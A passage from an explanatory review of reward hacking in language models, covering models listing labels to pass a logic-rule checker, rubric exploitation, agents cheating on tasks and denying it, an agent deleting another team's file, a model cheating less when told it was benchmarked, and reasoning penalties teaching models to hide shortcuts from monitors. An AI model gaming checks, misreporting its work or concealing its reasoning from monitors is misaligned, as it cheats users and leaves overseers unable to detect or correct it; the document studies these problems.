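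Someone has to notice the problem before making any such repair. AJAR's record of surviving arguments can help because it shows that "stored too much" and "gave a lot" alternate, whereas alternating low and high rewards only suggest that something is wrong. Alcaraz's methods would not help here, because the building does not defeat any norm.

### Answers that pass the check

Researchers have measured reward hacking in language models. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logic rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tested whether the rule labelled every train in the puzzle correctly.

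Some models instead listed each train's label, such as "train 0 is eastbound" and "train 1 is eastbound". The checker accepts such a list because every label is correct. A less obvious version looked like a rule but only listed the names of individual cars.

To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed all trains and cars and applied the model's answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They found shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and in Olmo 3, which had trained with rewards from automatic checkers, and none in the models without such training. Harder puzzles led to more shortcuts, with 40 across all models in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

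These models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model with different checkers. The gap between the reward and the score on renamed puzzles began to grow midway through training with the original checker, but stayed near zero with a checker that renamed the objects. This is good evidence that the original checker caused the shortcuts, although only one type of puzzle was tested. Renaming leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, so a model could still pass with a long rule that describes each eastbound train separately.

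A rubric can have similar gaps even when the judge applies it correctly. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger of their two judges, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, but judges without it preferred the original's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so a model could raise its score by adding claims, with little risk of losing points if some were wrong or irrelevant.

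The same researchers propose a way to detect exploitation of a weak judge without consulting a better one. The model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. This difference in likelihood shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, about when the stronger judges' scores peaked. The weak judge's scores kept rising. Because the test measures progress towards the rubric, it probably cannot detect what the rubric leaves out.

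Models that carry out tasks on a computer also take shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios. The rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*), and was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*). One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

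Low rates like these may not carry over to other situations. In one environment with a deliberate loophole, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this result as very tentative. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The line may have reduced cheating in Fable 5.2 by signalling that it was being watched, or by making clearer that shortcuts were unwelcome.

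### Punishing what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes shows whether they are trying to follow an instruction or only to pass a check. In a transcript from Apollo Research, a model told not to use code considered whether anyone would know if it did, concluded that a monitor would see its function calls, and decided to comply. In another transcript, a model given an impossible coding task considered which hidden tests might catch it.

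A developer who finds plans to cheat in a model's reasoning may want to penalise them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

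The model did not become more honest in its solutions. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

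The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's explanation that the reasoning-based penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

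The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but the model could also avoid it by taking shortcuts without writing about them. Training therefore made the written reasoning less useful for finding the shortcuts that remained. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that written reasoning is incomplete even without such a penalty.

### Are explicit rules easier to repair or easier to exploit?

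Chaput argues that explicit rules make reward hacking easier to find and fix. The train puzzles support the claim that it is easier to fix. Once Helff and colleagues could state what the checker failed to test, they added the test, and the shortcut no longer earned reward. A neural reward model has no single line that a designer could correct like this.

Designers can also look for loopholes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* does this by fuzzing, or feeding a checker many altered inputs to see which it wrongly accepts. The paper warns about checkers that run only the tests a model can see, or that accept a program's printed output as proof that it works. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training.

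There is less evidence that readable rules help people find loopholes. Chaput did not test whether people understand the argument graphs, and the hoarding example is hypothetical. Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcuts by testing the models' answers on renamed puzzles, not by reading the checker's rules.

The opposing view is that an explicit rule gives the agent a fixed target, and that more training makes the agent better at meeting the rule's wording without its purpose. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) makes a related argument about safety rules with an imperfect monitor. For example, suppose an agent earns 6 for obeying a rule and 10 for breaking it, but loses 20 if the monitor detects the violation. With a detection probability of 0.3, breaking the rule earns 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 on average, so the agent should obey. If the agent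 learns to hide violations and the probability falls to 0.1, breaking the rule earns 8 on average, which is more than the 6 for obeying.

An agent optimising for reward then has an incentive to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its author wanted. Baum adds that extra training in good behaviour may not solve this, because an agent that can recognise such training may learn to respect rules only during it. The argument is based on an analysis of incentives, not on an experiment. Fable 5.2 behaved differently when told about the benchmark, which is consistent with the argument but does not confirm it.

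Helff and colleagues' results fit the fixed-target view better, since GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts when it had more computation for each puzzle. Randomly leaving out criteria, as in *Rubric Dropout*, helps, which also suggests that a fixed target is part of the problem, because the model then never trains on exactly the same rubric twice.

But a learned reward model also stays fixed unless developers keep updating it. *RubricArmor* cites earlier research in which training against a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a more reliable reward model. Building the rules into a neural network therefore does not stop an agent from exploiting them. None of these experiments trained the same model with explicit rules and with a learned reward to compare how many loopholes it found and how many the designers could repair.

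How a rule is repaired probably matters more than whether people can read it. The new argument against hoarding blocks one sequence of actions, and the agent can get around it by waiting an hour. Renaming the trains blocks every list of names, because it tests a general property of good answers, that they do not depend on names. Designers still need a way to find problems they did not think to test for. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes checking the correctness of a sample of the model's answers during training and using the results to correct the updates. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this reduces reward hacking and makes the answers more accurate.
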